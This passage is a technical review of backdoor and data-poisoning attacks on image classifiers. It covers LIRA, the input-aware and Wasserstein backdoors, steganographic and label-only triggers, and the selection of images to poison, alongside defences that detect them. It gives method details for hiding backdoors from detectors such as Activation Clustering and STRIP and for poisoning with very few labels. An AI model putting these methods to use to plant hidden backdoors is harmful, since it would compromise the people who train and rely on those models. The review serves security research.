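Nguyen and Tran present their triggers' close resemblance to the noise in adversarial examples as an advantage. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that if the two look alike, an attacker could use adversarial examples, which also differ from image to image, and never tamper with the model. After Nguyen and Tran replied, the reviewer was still not persuaded of the method's practical value, and pointed out that an attacker who controls training should achieve more than one who does not.

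This is a serious objection, and the main experiments contain no comparison that would settle it. A fair test would train the same generator against a clean classifier and measure how much the attack's success rate drops. The trojanvision library makes this possible with a setting that freezes the classifier's parameters and trains only the generators. The results on smoothed images suggest that the backdoor may add some robustness, but without the same test on adversarial examples they do not show how much.

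### What the attacker has to build and keep

The input-aware attack needs a second network, and a third if the mask has its own generator, whereas a BadNets attacker needs only an image editor and a white square. By a rough count of the layers that Nguyen and Tran list, the pattern generator has about 0.7 million parameters. A standard ResNet-18, the family their classifier belongs to, has 11.2 million according to *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022). Although the extra networks are small, they add work at every step of training. Nguyen and Tran's algorithm generates triggers for two images and computes the diversity loss before it chooses a mode, even when it then trains the classifier on a clean image.

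The trojanvision documentation lists six numerical settings for the attack: the weights of the diversity loss and of a penalty on the mask, the mask density, the length of the mask training, and the shares of attack and cross-trigger images. Wu and colleagues varied two settings related to trigger strength and found that both affected the attack success rate.

The attacker must also balance two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters, because the classifier and the generator must each adapt as the other changes. The classifier learns to recognise triggers that the generator is still changing. Nguyen and Tran train the classifier with stochastic gradient descent and the generator with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Both start with a learning rate of 0.01, which falls tenfold every 100 passes through the data.

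The attacker still needs the generator after the model is deployed. For every new image, they have to run it to produce a trigger, then alter the pixels before the classifier receives them. This is awkward in the physical world, because a person standing in front of a camera cannot know the exact picture it will take. The cross-trigger tests pair different images from a dataset, so they don't show whether a trigger made for one photograph of a sign would still work on another photograph of the same sign, where the change is smaller.

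Salem and colleagues point out that an attacker could print their square triggers and attach them to an object. Their generator can also draw many triggers for the same image, so blocking one does not block the rest. Nguyen and Tran give up both advantages to get triggers that are hard to reuse.

### Why joint training needs control of training

To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how a small change in its parameters would affect the classifier's answer. With θ for the generator's parameters and L for the classification loss, the chain rule of calculus splits this into steps:

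∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂f · ∂f/∂T · ∂T/∂p · ∂p/∂θ

The factors, read from right to left, describe how the generator's parameters change the pattern, how the pattern changes the triggered image, how that image changes the classifier's output, and how the output changes the loss. The attacker can compute ∂p/∂θ from the generator alone, and ∂T/∂p is the mask m. But ∂f/∂T depends on every layer of the victim's classifier and on its current parameters, which change at each training step. Someone who only contributed images to the dataset before training cannot access those parameters or submit new triggers as the parameters change.

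An attacker who controls training can also add other goals to it, such as evading detection. Salem and colleagues tested c-BaN against 50 trained detectors, and 49 recognised the backdoored model. After they added a training penalty based on their own detector, only one of the 50 did.

Wu and colleagues accordingly classify the input-aware attack as requiring control of training. They put WaNet in the same category, although its warp is fixed before training and needs no information from the classifier. The category therefore includes both attacks that cannot work without training control and attacks whose designers only assumed it.

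Once a trigger generator is trained, the attacker does not always need to control the victim's training. Salem and colleagues trained BaN and c-BaN on CIFAR-10, converted the colour triggers to grey, and used them to poison MNIST images for a new classifier that they trained normally. Attack success was again 100%. The poisoning rate could drop to about 10%, whereas joint training of c-BaN on MNIST had needed 30% for a fully reliable backdoor. An attacker can also train a generator against a surrogate model, a private stand-in for the victim's classifier. But BaN's triggers work on any image, so a new classifier can learn them more easily than triggers that have to match the image.

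Input-aware triggers may lose much of their stealth without joint training. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* tests Nguyen and Tran's trigger as a data-poisoning attack and uses STRIP to search the training set. On CIFAR-10, STRIP caught 99.8% of the images poisoned with this trigger, compared with 4.3% for WaNet, while wrongly flagging about 10% of clean images in both cases. Nguyen and Tran's jointly trained models had evaded STRIP, though their test applied it to incoming images instead of the training set. Despite that difference, the gap suggests that using a different trigger for each image is not enough to evade STRIP unless the classifier also learns to reject mismatched triggers.

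## LIRA: learning the trigger and the backdoored model together

LIRA (learnable, imperceptible and robust backdoor attack) uses a trigger generator, as the input-aware attack does, but limits how much the generator can change any pixel. In *LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues present it as an alternative to earlier trigger functions, most of which they say were "manually defined" and stayed fixed while the classifier trained. They argue that an attacker who chooses a patch or warp before training the model gets a weaker attack and a trigger that people can still see.

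A learned trigger can be tailored to one classifier and vary from image to image. Learning also automates the choice of trigger, which should make attacks quicker to design, according to LIRA. LIRA claims to be the first work to learn both the trigger function and the backdoored classifier, but BaN and the input-aware attack had already done so in 2020. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022), a later paper from the same group, describes earlier input-aware attacks as training a generator while inserting the backdoor. LIRA's additions were a limit on the trigger's visibility and a precise statement of the problem the two networks are trained together to solve.

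### A problem inside a problem

The trigger function adds generated noise to the image:

T(x) = x + g(x), where every value in g(x) lies between −ε and ε

Let w stand for the classifier's parameters, θ for the generator's and L for the classification loss. The attacker looks for the w that minimises

Σ [α · L(f(x), y) + β · L(f(T(x)), c(y))]

where, for that w, the generator uses the θ that minimises

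Σ L(f(T(x)), c(y))

The attacker trains the classifier to minimize the first sum, which combines a loss for labelling clean images correctly, weighted by α, with a loss for giving triggered images the target label, weighted by β. The generator is trained only to make the classifier give triggered images the target label. The best generator depends on the classifier, so the attacker cannot fix one network before training the other.

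*LIRA* sets both weights to 0.5. Other weights changed which of the two accuracies rose first, but both ended up in the same place.

Both sums run over the whole training set, so the classifier trains on a clean copy and a triggered copy of every image. The poisoning rate in its usual sense therefore hardly applies to LIRA, whereas WaNet relabels a tenth of the images.

These formulas don't require the triggers to differ between images. The input-aware attack needed a diversity loss and cross-trigger examples to make them differ, and LIRA has neither. Its designers expect the noise to vary because the generator takes the image as input, but they did not test whether noise made for one image also works on another.

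### Two stages of training

Doan, Lao and colleagues found that updating both networks on every batch of images makes training unstable, and they compare it to training a generative adversarial network. Suppose the generator finds noise that makes the classifier slightly more likely to label frogs as airplanes. The classifier's boundary between the two classes shifts to count these noisy frogs as airplanes, and some clean frogs are then misclassified too. By the time further training has corrected that, the generator is producing different noise. Training can also stall if the backdoor becomes easy too soon, leaving the classifier with poor accuracy on clean images.

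The comparison is loose because LIRA's two networks, like BaN's, are trained toward the same goal. Training is unstable because the trigger keeps changing and the classifier must also classify clean inputs correctly.

LIRA's first stage therefore keeps two versions of the generator, one in use and one in draft. Each batch involves three steps:

1. A trial copy of the classifier takes one training step on clean images and on images triggered by the draft generator.
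2. The draft generator takes a step towards making that trial copy choose the target label.
3. The real classifier takes its own step, on clean images and on images triggered by the generator in use.

After a full pass through the training data, LIRA replaces the trigger generator in use with the draft generator. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a batch size of 128 gives the classifier 391 steps to adapt before the triggers change.

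This was enough for MNIST, where an ordinary classifier needs only two or three passes over the training data. On the other datasets, an ordinary classifier needs several hundred passes, and the backdoored classifier was still less accurate than an ordinary one on clean images. The second stage therefore freezes the generator and trains only the classifier, on clean and triggered images as before.

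*Supplementary Materials for LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues) reports that the first stage lasts 50 of 1,000 passes. For the remaining 95% of training, LIRA fits a classifier to a fixed trigger function, a practice its designers criticise in earlier attacks, although LIRA's function is one learned by a network.

The short first stage also helps explain why LIRA reports almost the same training time as for WaNet. But it gives no hours, and the same number of passes can require different amounts of computation. In the published algorithm, the classifier processes two versions of every image, and the trial copy adds more computation in the first stage.

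### What learning gained

*LIRA* compares the attack with WaNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. Clean accuracy was the same for both attacks to within one percentage point. The attack success rates were these:

| Dataset | WaNet, all-to-one | LIRA, all-to-one | WaNet, all-to-all | LIRA, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
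| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| GTSRB | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

WaNet already left little room for improvement in the all-to-one attack, so the complaint that hand-designed attacks are weak is not very convincing. In the all-to-all attack on Tiny ImageNet, LIRA and WaNet both reach a success rate of about 0.58, which is also the models' accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy limits the success rate here, as it did for WaNet on faces, and a better trigger cannot raise that limit.

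Learning the trigger had a clearer advantage in Marksman, a more ambitious attack by the same group. Marksman's generator takes a target label along with the image, so the attacker can choose any wrong answer at the time of the attack. Doan and colleagues first tried a simpler approach, training one model on a separate hand-designed trigger for each class, but either clean accuracy dropped noticeably or the attack success rate was too low. A single generator that learned all the triggers together avoided this problem and reached 100% success in several experiments. Its limit on pixel changes was 0.05, ten times LIRA's, so it could alter images more.

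### Did the same people judge every trigger?

LIRA improves on WaNet mainly by making the trigger harder to see. Its designers repeated the WaNet paper's traffic-sign test with 40 volunteers, who were wrong about 60.8% of the triggered images and 40.0% of the clean ones, or 50.4% overall.

*LIRA* reports these figures beside results for patches, blended patterns, imitation reflections and WaNet. All twelve of the older figures match those in Nguyen and Tran's WaNet study to a tenth of a percentage point, and new volunteers judging newly chosen signs would not reproduce them so exactly. The older figures almost certainly come from that study, and a different group judged only LIRA, although the paper describes the test as if one group had judged every method.

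The comparison between methods is therefore weaker than it looks, because the two groups probably saw different signs and may have had different instructions or taken different amounts of care. Careless volunteers would also score near 50%.

LIRA's figures can still be interpreted on their own. Its volunteers called 60.8% of the triggered signs genuine and 60.0% of the genuine ones, so the trigger made almost no difference to their answers. WaNet's volunteers accepted 38.6% of the triggered signs and 82.6% of the genuine ones, so they could often tell the two apart.

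### How small is 0.005?

LIRA's experiments use ε = 0.005. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the network sees those values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then 0.005 corresponds to

0.005 × 255 = 1.275 brightness levels

A pixel with brightness 100 can therefore move to anywhere between 98.725 and 101.275.

The paper doesn't explicitly state the scale of its pixel values, but it puts the changes at between a thousandth and a two-hundredth of the input. A two-hundredth is 0.005, which fits a range of 0 to 1. Some image pipelines use −1 to 1 instead, and on that scale 0.005 would be only 0.64 levels.

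None of these fractions fits in an 8-bit file, the ordinary kind. Saving the image rounds 101.275 to 101, and a pixel that the generator moved to 100.4 goes back to 100. Assuming the 0-to-1 scale and an original that was itself an 8-bit image, rounding has these effects:

| Limit ε | Largest change before saving | Largest change after saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.255 levels | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.51 levels | 1 |
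| 0.005 | 1.275 levels | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 levels | 3 |

At a limit of 0.005, the saved trigger changes each pixel value by at most one level, and noise below about 39% of the limit is lost. Part of the pattern probably survives, especially if the generator pushes most pixels close to the limit. At 0.002, a pixel keeps its change only if its noise is within 2% of the limit, yet Doan and colleagues report a nearly optimal attack at that setting.

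The main paper tests even lower limits and reports no significant difference in performance from 0.001 to 0.1. If the scale is 0 to 1, an image altered at the 0.001 limit would be identical to the original once saved, so a classifier would give both files the same answer. The attack at that setting would work only on image data in memory that hasn't been saved. The experiments don't test saved images, whereas WaNet's trigger still worked after images were displayed on a screen and photographed.

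This problem came up earlier in research on adversarial examples. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that rounding rarely matters when an attack changes pixels by 10% but can't be ignored for much smaller changes. It counts an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding. In *Walking on the Edge* (2019), the images most at risk are those just past the border between two classes, because rounding can push them back across it. *DMS* (2024) chooses the direction of rounding for each pixel to limit the loss. LIRA's images may survive rounding better than these, since its classifier has trained on the trigger and may place triggered images well inside the target class, but only a test on saved files would show whether they do.

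JPEG files are harsher because JPEG also discards fine detail to save space. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) found that many invisible triggers depend on that detail. Stronger compression sharply reduced attack success, as did removing the fine detail from triggered test images. The paper is mainly about poisoned datasets that someone has to store and send. LIRA's attacker can avoid compression during training by keeping the images in memory, but may still have to upload a triggered image to the finished model.

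The public code adds another uncertainty about the trigger's size. The paper gives one limit on the noise, 0.005, for both learning the trigger and training the final classifier. The examples in LIRA's code repository (khoadoan106, *Implementations of Backdoor Attacks*) use 0.1 for the first stage and 0.01 for the second. BackdoorBench's *attack.LIRA* also has separate limits for the two stages. The repository's examples therefore produce noise up to twice as strong as in the published experiments, from a generator trained with a limit 20 times as large.

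### Hiding the trigger inside the model

LIRA also evaded Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Fine-Pruning. Its designers argue that STRIP fails because the noise made for a blend of two images differs from the sum of the noises made for each. A simpler explanation may be that a second image laid over the first swamps a trigger of about one brightness level.

A trigger that is invisible in the image may still be detectable in the model's features, the numbers that the classifier computes just before its final answer. Doan and colleagues first tested LIRA for this with Spectral Signature, a defence that finds the direction in which the features vary most and flags images that lie unusually far along it. With 5,000 clean and 500 triggered images from each dataset, the two groups overlapped completely, so the test found no sign of the trigger.

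*Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, from the same year, suggests that this test missed something. Doan, Lao and Li trained a version of their attack "similar to LIRA", and the model's features for clean and triggered images formed clearly separate clusters. They designed a new attack, the Wasserstein backdoor, to merge these clusters. It keeps LIRA's additive noise and two stages of training, but also penalizes the generator for any difference between the features of clean and triggered images.

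The penalty is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. The distance is hard to compute when each point is a list of 512 numbers, but easy when the points lie on a line, because one can sort both sets and pair them in order. If the clean images lie at 1, 2 and 4 and the triggered ones at 2, 3 and 6, the gaps between pairs are 1, 1 and 2. The distance is the square root of the mean squared gap, √((1 + 1 + 4) ÷ 3) ≈ 1.41.

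The attack therefore projects the features onto lines and combines the distances. Random lines mostly miss the differences that matter, so a reliable estimate can take thousands of them. Doan and colleagues instead take the directions that the classifier's last layer uses to score each class, one line per class, or ten for CIFAR-10.

They offer a proof that this shortcut is a true distance, equal to zero only when the two sets match. The proof assumes that the projection loses no information, but ten lines cannot capture everything in 512 dimensions. Two sets of features that differ only at right angles to all ten lines would have a distance of zero, yet a defender who looks in other directions might still find a difference.

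Measurements in Doan and colleagues' supplement show how much the penalty helped. The first column of figures gives the distance between two random subsets of the clean data, as a baseline. The others give the distance between clean and triggered images that the model assigns to the same class:

| Dataset and attack | Clean against clean | WaNet | LIRA | Wasserstein backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
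| MNIST, all-to-one | 0.010 | 0.351 | 0.325 | 0.045 |
| MNIST, all-to-all | 0.006 | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 0.027 | 0.253 | 0.261 | 0.084 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 0.027 | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.125 |

LIRA's trigger is much harder to see than WaNet's, but it changes the features about as much. The Wasserstein backdoor reduces this change by about two thirds on CIFAR-10 and by more on MNIST, though the change is still at least three times the baseline.

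The remaining difference was too small for Activation Clustering to detect. This defence splits the images of each predicted class into groups by their features. On a scale where 1 means the groups separate clean from triggered images perfectly and 0 means they do no better than chance, BadNets scored at least 0.979 and the Wasserstein backdoor at most 0.101. Adversarial Embedding, an earlier attack with the same aim, scored up to 0.642, and its attack success rate was as low as 74%.

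Hiding in the features reduced the Wasserstein backdoor's attack success only slightly. Its all-to-one success rate was 0.99 on all four datasets, and in the all-to-all attack it scored up to three points lower than LIRA. Its pixel limit was 0.01, twice LIRA's. The evidence that people cannot see the trigger consists of sample pictures, with no human study.

Backdoors can also leave traces in a model's parameters. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 12 attacks, most of them built to hide in the image or the features, and found that these left a few neurons strongly tied to the backdoor. Defences that work on the parameters could find or weaken those neurons.

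### What took the place of hand design

LIRA moves the manual design choices from the image distortion to the training procedure. WaNet uses a hand-chosen kind of distortion, grid and strength. In LIRA, the attacker instead sets the pixel limit, the two loss weights, the batch size, two learning rates and the lengths of three training loops, and designs the generator. Doan and colleagues found only a slight difference between a simple generator and a more complex one, and the loss weights had little effect within the range they tried.

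That makes the attacker more dependent on training access. An outsider can apply a warp to a folder of images, but LIRA's generator, like the input-aware one, has to train against the classifier as it changes. The Wasserstein backdoor also needs the classifier's features and last-layer parameters, which keep changing too. Li and colleagues note that attacks built to survive compression also typically require some control over how the victim's model trains.

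*LIRA* assumes full access to the victim's model and attributes the same threat model to several earlier studies. Two of these assume less access. Chen and colleagues' insider could only add photographs, and in Turner, Tsipras and Madry's clean-label attack the user trains the classifier, which *LIRA*'s supplement correctly describes as a different threat model. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides earlier research into attacks that poison a dataset for users to train on and attacks that train a model alongside a generator.

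LIRA's second stage is closer to ordinary data poisoning because the generator is fixed and the classifier trains on images and labels. But the classifier enters that stage already trained on the generator's noise, which was optimized for that classifier. The experiments do not show whether a victim's own network, trained from scratch on a folder of LIRA's images, would learn the same backdoor, or whether the trigger would survive being saved to image files.

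## Attackers who supply images or labels but do not train the model

LIRA and the input-aware attack train a trigger generator against the victim's classifier, so the attacker has to run the victim's training. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li et al., 2021) trains its generator to hide a short string of text in an image, and this training doesn't involve a classifier. The attacker uses the generator to alter some of the images in a dataset, and the victim trains on that dataset in the usual way.

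This attacker can influence training only through the data and knows nothing about the victim's network, loss or training schedule. Once the model is deployed, the attacker can send it images and see its predictions, like any other user.

### Hiding a string in each poisoned image

Steganography means concealing a message inside something that looks ordinary. Li and colleagues took their design from StegaStamp, a system for hiding links in photographs. StegaStamp trains two networks together. The encoder takes an image and a string and returns a slightly altered image, and the decoder is trained to recover the string from the altered image alone. One part of the loss measures the decoder's errors. The other parts penalise visible changes to the image, partly by using a third network trained to detect altered images.

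The trigger function is T(x) = E(x, s), where E is the encoder, s is the string and x is the image. The trigger is the difference E(x, s) − x. The string is the same for every image and could be the name of the target label, such as "goldfish", or a random character. Because the encoder also takes the image as input, hiding "goldfish" in a picture of a bullfrog changes the pixels differently from hiding it in a picture of a dumbbell.

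The attacker encodes the string in some training images, relabels them as goldfish and hands over the dataset. To use the backdoor, the attacker runs a new image through the same encoder with the same string.

According to Li and colleagues, the classifier learns to map the string to the target label, but it may only be learning to detect traces that the encoder leaves. Every poisoned image contains the same string and no clean image contains any, so a network could fit the labels without distinguishing one string from another. In the first version of WaNet, the classifier similarly learned the traces of resampling instead of the warp. Testing the backdoor with a different string would help settle the question.

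### Results on photographs and faces

Li and colleagues used 100,000 training photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, and pictures of 100 celebrities. They poisoned 10% of each training set and trained a standard ResNet-18:

| Measure | ImageNet subset | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, honest training | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Clean accuracy, backdoored | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Attack success rate | 99.5% | 100% |
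| Attack success rate with another image's trigger | 23.3% | 98.1% |
| Attack success rate with an encoder trained on the other dataset | 99.4% | 99.5% |

A poisoning rate of 2% was enough for a success rate above 95% on both datasets.

The triggers are sample-specific in that their pixels differ, but on faces they are almost completely interchangeable. Li and colleagues suggest this is because faces resemble one another. In the input-aware attack, the attacker trained the classifier to reject mismatched triggers. An attacker who only supplies data has no equivalent of that training unless they also add mismatched examples to the dataset.

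The backdoored models nevertheless evaded Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Fine-Pruning did little better. Attack success stayed above 95% after it removed a fifth of the neurons in the last convolutional layer.

The trigger changes images more than the word "invisible" suggests. On ImageNet, the largest change to any pixel value in an image averaged 83 of 255 brightness levels, and the reported signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to a typical change of about 11 levels. LIRA limited changes to about one level. Li and colleagues print examples and say the altered images look natural, but they did not test this with volunteers.

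### What the attacker still has to do

Training the encoder and decoder took 7 hours 35 minutes on the ImageNet subset and 3 hours 40 minutes on the faces. Encoding takes 0.2 seconds per image, so poisoning 10,000 images takes about 33 minutes. The attacker does all of this before the victim starts training and needs nothing from the victim.

An attacker can also avoid most of this work by reusing one trained encoder for many attacks. In the last row of the table, an encoder trained on faces worked almost as well for poisoning ImageNet photographs as one trained on those photographs, provided that the images were the same size.

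### Watermarking models as triggers

Someone else may already have trained a suitable encoder. Watermarking models do the same task when they hide a string in a picture so that its owner can later prove where it came from. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses three of these models to put a backdoor in InstructPix2Pix, which edits a picture according to a written instruction. The backdoored editor will turn a church into a mosque when given an ordinary photograph and that instruction, but if the photograph carries the watermark, it produces a fixed picture chosen in advance. One intended use is to let people watermark their own photographs to block unauthorised edits.

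They fine-tuned the editor on 10,000 pairs of pictures at a poisoning rate of 10%. False alarms are clean images that produced the fixed picture, and a higher fidelity score means that the watermark changes the image less:

| Watermarking model | Attack success rate | False alarms | Image fidelity (PSNR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 95.6% | 0.0% | 31.9 |
| RoSteALS | 89.4% | 0.3% | 28.4 |
| VINE | 55.2% | 11.4% | 37.9 |

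VINE's watermark is the best hidden but works worst as a trigger. Chen and colleagues found that it also causes the smallest change in the compressed representation that the editor works with, which leaves the editor less to learn from.

The attack as tested used more than released models and poisoned data. Chen and colleagues used the released versions of VINE and RoSteALS, but they trained StegaStamp, the most successful of the three, on 100,000 images themselves. They also added a term to the editor's training loss, which someone who only supplies data cannot do. Without that term, attack success fell to 62.4% with StegaStamp and 34.2% with RoSteALS. These figures are a better guide to what poisoned data can achieve alone.

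Their experiments help answer whether a model can read the hidden string. When they paired different strings with different output pictures, attack success stayed about the same. The editing model must have distinguished the strings, because traces of the encoder alone could not have determined which picture to produce. A classifier trained with only one string does not need to read it.

### Backdoors made only of wrong labels

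A person paid to label someone else's photographs cannot run them through an encoder, but can still install a clean-image backdoor by changing only the labels. The trigger is usually a feature that some of the images already contain.

An early attack of this kind targeted models that list every object in a scene. Its trigger was a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, and the attacker falsified the labels of training images that contained the whole combination. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* argues that this is hardly a backdoor in the usual sense, because the attacker cannot add the trigger to a picture of their choice and must find a scene that already contains it.

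The FLIP attack, from *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, lets the attacker pick an artificial trigger that appears in none of the training images. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, describe how it works:

1. The attacker privately trains "expert" models on a copy of the dataset in which some images do carry the trigger, and records how the experts' parameters change during training.
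2. The attacker searches for labels that would make a new model's parameters follow the same path when it trains on the untouched images.
3. The search produces a score for every class on every image. The attacker changes the labels of the images where a wrong class beats the correct one by the widest margin.

Dey and Islam reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 with trucks as the source class, deer as the target and a faint wave pattern as the trigger. The attack changed 1,500 of the 50,000 labels, a poisoning rate of 3%. Most of the changed labels were on images of trucks, and most of the new labels were "deer". The victim's model then classified 99.7% of trucks with the wave pattern as deer, although no training image contained the pattern. Its clean accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 92.6% for a model trained on unaltered labels.

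A victim who knows what accuracy to expect might notice a three-point loss, and the loss is uneven across classes. In tests by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), reported in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, FLIP lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points across classes, but by as much as 13.3 points in the source class.

Xu and colleagues also found that FLIP depends heavily on the expert models resembling the victim's model. Its success rate was 86.3% on a network from the same family but 3.4% on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. Dey and Islam, however, cite FLIP's own experiments as showing that the experts need not match the victim's model. Part of the disagreement may come from the task, since Xu and colleagues used FLIP to redirect every class to one target, which is harder than making a model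 classify trucks as deer.

### A network that looks for the feature

Xu and colleagues argue that earlier clean-image attacks reduced accuracy so much because their triggers were hard to learn and therefore needed many wrong labels. Their method searches the dataset for a feature that is as easy to learn as possible. The feature must occur naturally in some of the images, be easy for a network to detect, and have little to do with what the images show.

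The search uses a conditional InfoGAN, a variant of the generative adversarial network, and involves three networks. The generator G takes a real image x, its correct label y and a switch c, which is 0 or 1, and returns an altered image x̂ = G(x, c, y). The discriminator D tries to tell altered images from real ones. The recogniser Q looks at an altered image and guesses whether the switch was 0 or 1. With E for the average over images, G and Q try to minimise the following quantity while D tries to maximise it:

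E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂, y))] − λ · E[log Q(c | x̂, y)]

The first two terms are high when D can detect the altered images, so G learns to make changes that look like natural variation. The last term is low when Q predicts the switch correctly, so G also learns to make the two settings easy to tell apart. The weight λ balances realism against ease of recognition. All three networks receive the correct label, and the switch is set at random regardless of class. This encourages G to use a difference that occurs within classes, such as how dark a frog is, instead of one that separates frogs from trucks.

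Once Q is trained, the attacker runs it on the real training images. Each image's score is the probability Q gives to c = 1 minus the probability it gives to c = 0. If Q gives a greenish truck a 90% probability of having the feature, the truck scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The attacker relabels the highest-scoring images outside the target class. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.5% means relabeling 225 of the 45,000 images in the other nine classes.

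In most datasets, the network used a colour feature as the trigger, sometimes combined with position or contrast. On the greyscale digits of MNIST, the trigger was stroke thickness. The attacker has limited control over which feature becomes the trigger. When Xu and colleagues changed the learning rate, the trigger at one setting became a frame around the picture.

In the conference version, Xu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 92.1% across six datasets at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, with a loss of 0.6% in clean accuracy. The best earlier method needed a poisoning rate of 10% to reach 50.9% success and lost 8.6% in clean accuracy. With only 0.1% of labels changed, the attack by Xu and colleagues succeeded 98.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 45.9% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and far fewer pictures of each.

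Any trigger that occurs naturally causes some loss of accuracy. If one training image in 200 has the feature strongly enough for the attacker to choose it, a similar share of ordinary test images probably has it too, and the backdoored model may misclassify them. In the conference version, Xu and colleagues state that the loss is directly proportional to the poisoning rate. In a later revision, they say only that the two tend to rise together. This more cautious claim is a better fit for evidence from a handful of methods.

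Attackers seem to do better by searching for a feature than by picking one by hand. In another test, Xu and colleagues relabelled the darkest 1% of CIFAR-10 images and trained a generator to darken pictures. That trigger succeeded 42.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the trigger found by the full method at the same poisoning rate. Darkness was the only hand-picked feature they tested this way, so a better choice might have done well.

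### How the attacker gets inputs with the feature

Xu and colleagues keep the generator, which adds the feature to any image when the switch is set to 1. Without it, an attacker would have to wait for a natural picture with the right colouring.

They also prove a lower limit on how often this works:

attack success rate ≥ 1 − δ − ε

Here δ is how often the victim's model fails to assign images like the relabelled ones to the target class. The mismatch ε measures how much the generator's images differ, as a group, from the relabelled images. If δ is 0.03 and ε is 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time.

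The mismatch is probably not small in practice, because Xu and colleagues' plots suggest that the generator adds the feature more strongly than it appears in the relabelled training images. The attack may work as well as it does because a classifier trained to respond to a slight tint responds more readily to a heavy one. The difference may also make the backdoor harder to remove, since a defender who studies the training set sees only the weak form of the trigger.

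The generator needs each image's correct label. An attacker who can look at the image can supply the label, but an automated attack would have to estimate it, and Xu and colleagues did not test how well the method works when the estimates are wrong.

A generator with this much freedom to change an image could turn a frog into an airplane, and a model without a backdoor would then also label it an airplane. To check whether this was happening, they altered every image in CIFAR-10, kept the correct labels and trained a new classifier on the altered images. It reached 91.2% accuracy, against 93.9% for a classifier trained and tested on the originals, so the altered images still contain most of what identifies their class. When they withheld the labels from the networks, accuracy on the same test fell to 14.3%, because the generator had begun to make all the images look much the same.

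The colour trigger also withstands JPEG compression. When the CIFAR-10 test images were compressed, the attack's success rate stayed at 100%, while that of Li and colleagues' steganographic trigger fell from 99.7% to 1.7%. The change in colour is visible, but nobody can recognise it as a trigger without knowing what the original image looked like.

Training the three networks takes at most two hours on one high-end graphics processor. Xu and colleagues chose the learning rates and λ separately for different datasets. The attacker does not need to see the whole dataset. With access to a tenth of the data, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 68.2% on CIFAR-100.

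### Checking the labels

The wrong labels are the main evidence of a clean-image attack, but a reviewer might reasonably blame them on a careless worker.

Dey and Islam tried to find FLIP's wrong labels automatically. They used DINOv2, a public network trained without labels, to compute features for every image, and deleted those that looked much more like another class than the one they were labeled as. Deleting about 6% of the training set cut the attack's success rate on trucks from 99.7% to 0.2% and restored most of the lost accuracy. When the attack made the model classify dogs as cats, which look more alike, about a quarter of triggered images still received the target label after the clean-up. An attacker who knew the method could also choose labels that avoided most of its checks.

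Dey and Islam did not test the generative attack. That attack picks images by features such as colour, so DINOv2 may still represent a relabelled truck as a truck, making it stand out among the deer. Xu and colleagues tried CleanLab, which looks for labels that a model gives a low probability, but it failed to isolate their relabelled images.

### Choosing which images to poison

The attacks covered so far put the effort into designing or finding a trigger. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the old visible patch and blended pattern, and focus on choosing which images should carry them. They poison 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, a poisoning rate of 0.04%.

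With so few examples, near-duplicates are a waste. Earlier selection methods score each image separately, for instance by how often a model forgets it during training, and the top 20 may all be similar pictures of red trucks. Yang and colleagues choose the images as a set:

1. They compute features for all images outside the target class with a public, pretrained network.
2. They divide the images into as many clusters as they have images to poison.
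3. They take the image closest to the centre of each cluster, add the trigger and change the label.

The attacker tries to keep the average squared distance between each candidate and the nearest chosen image small. Suppose six images lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and the attacker may poison two. Choosing those at 1 and 11 gives an average of 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Choosing those at 0 and 1 raises the average to 50.5, because neither is close to the images at 10, 11 and 12.

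With a plain patch on CIFAR-10, this selection reached an attack success rate of 98.3%, compared with 81.2% for 20 images chosen at random and 91.1% for the best earlier method. Clean accuracy did not change noticeably. The random result is almost as striking as the improvement, because it means that 20 images with a white square are usually enough even without careful selection.

Selection took 21 seconds. Counting how often a model forgets each image took 3,542 seconds, because it requires training a model first. Yang and colleagues also checked that the clusters contributed to the attack's success. Random images with the same mix of classes did 11 points worse, and a random image from each cluster, instead of the central one, did 7 points worse. A method that tries to leave no image far from a chosen one spread its choices too widely. It used its allotted images on unusual ones and succeeded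 only about half the time.

The attack's success rate fell to about 89% when the target was "frog", to 89.7% against a transformer, and to between 86% and 92% when the victim trained with the Adam optimiser.

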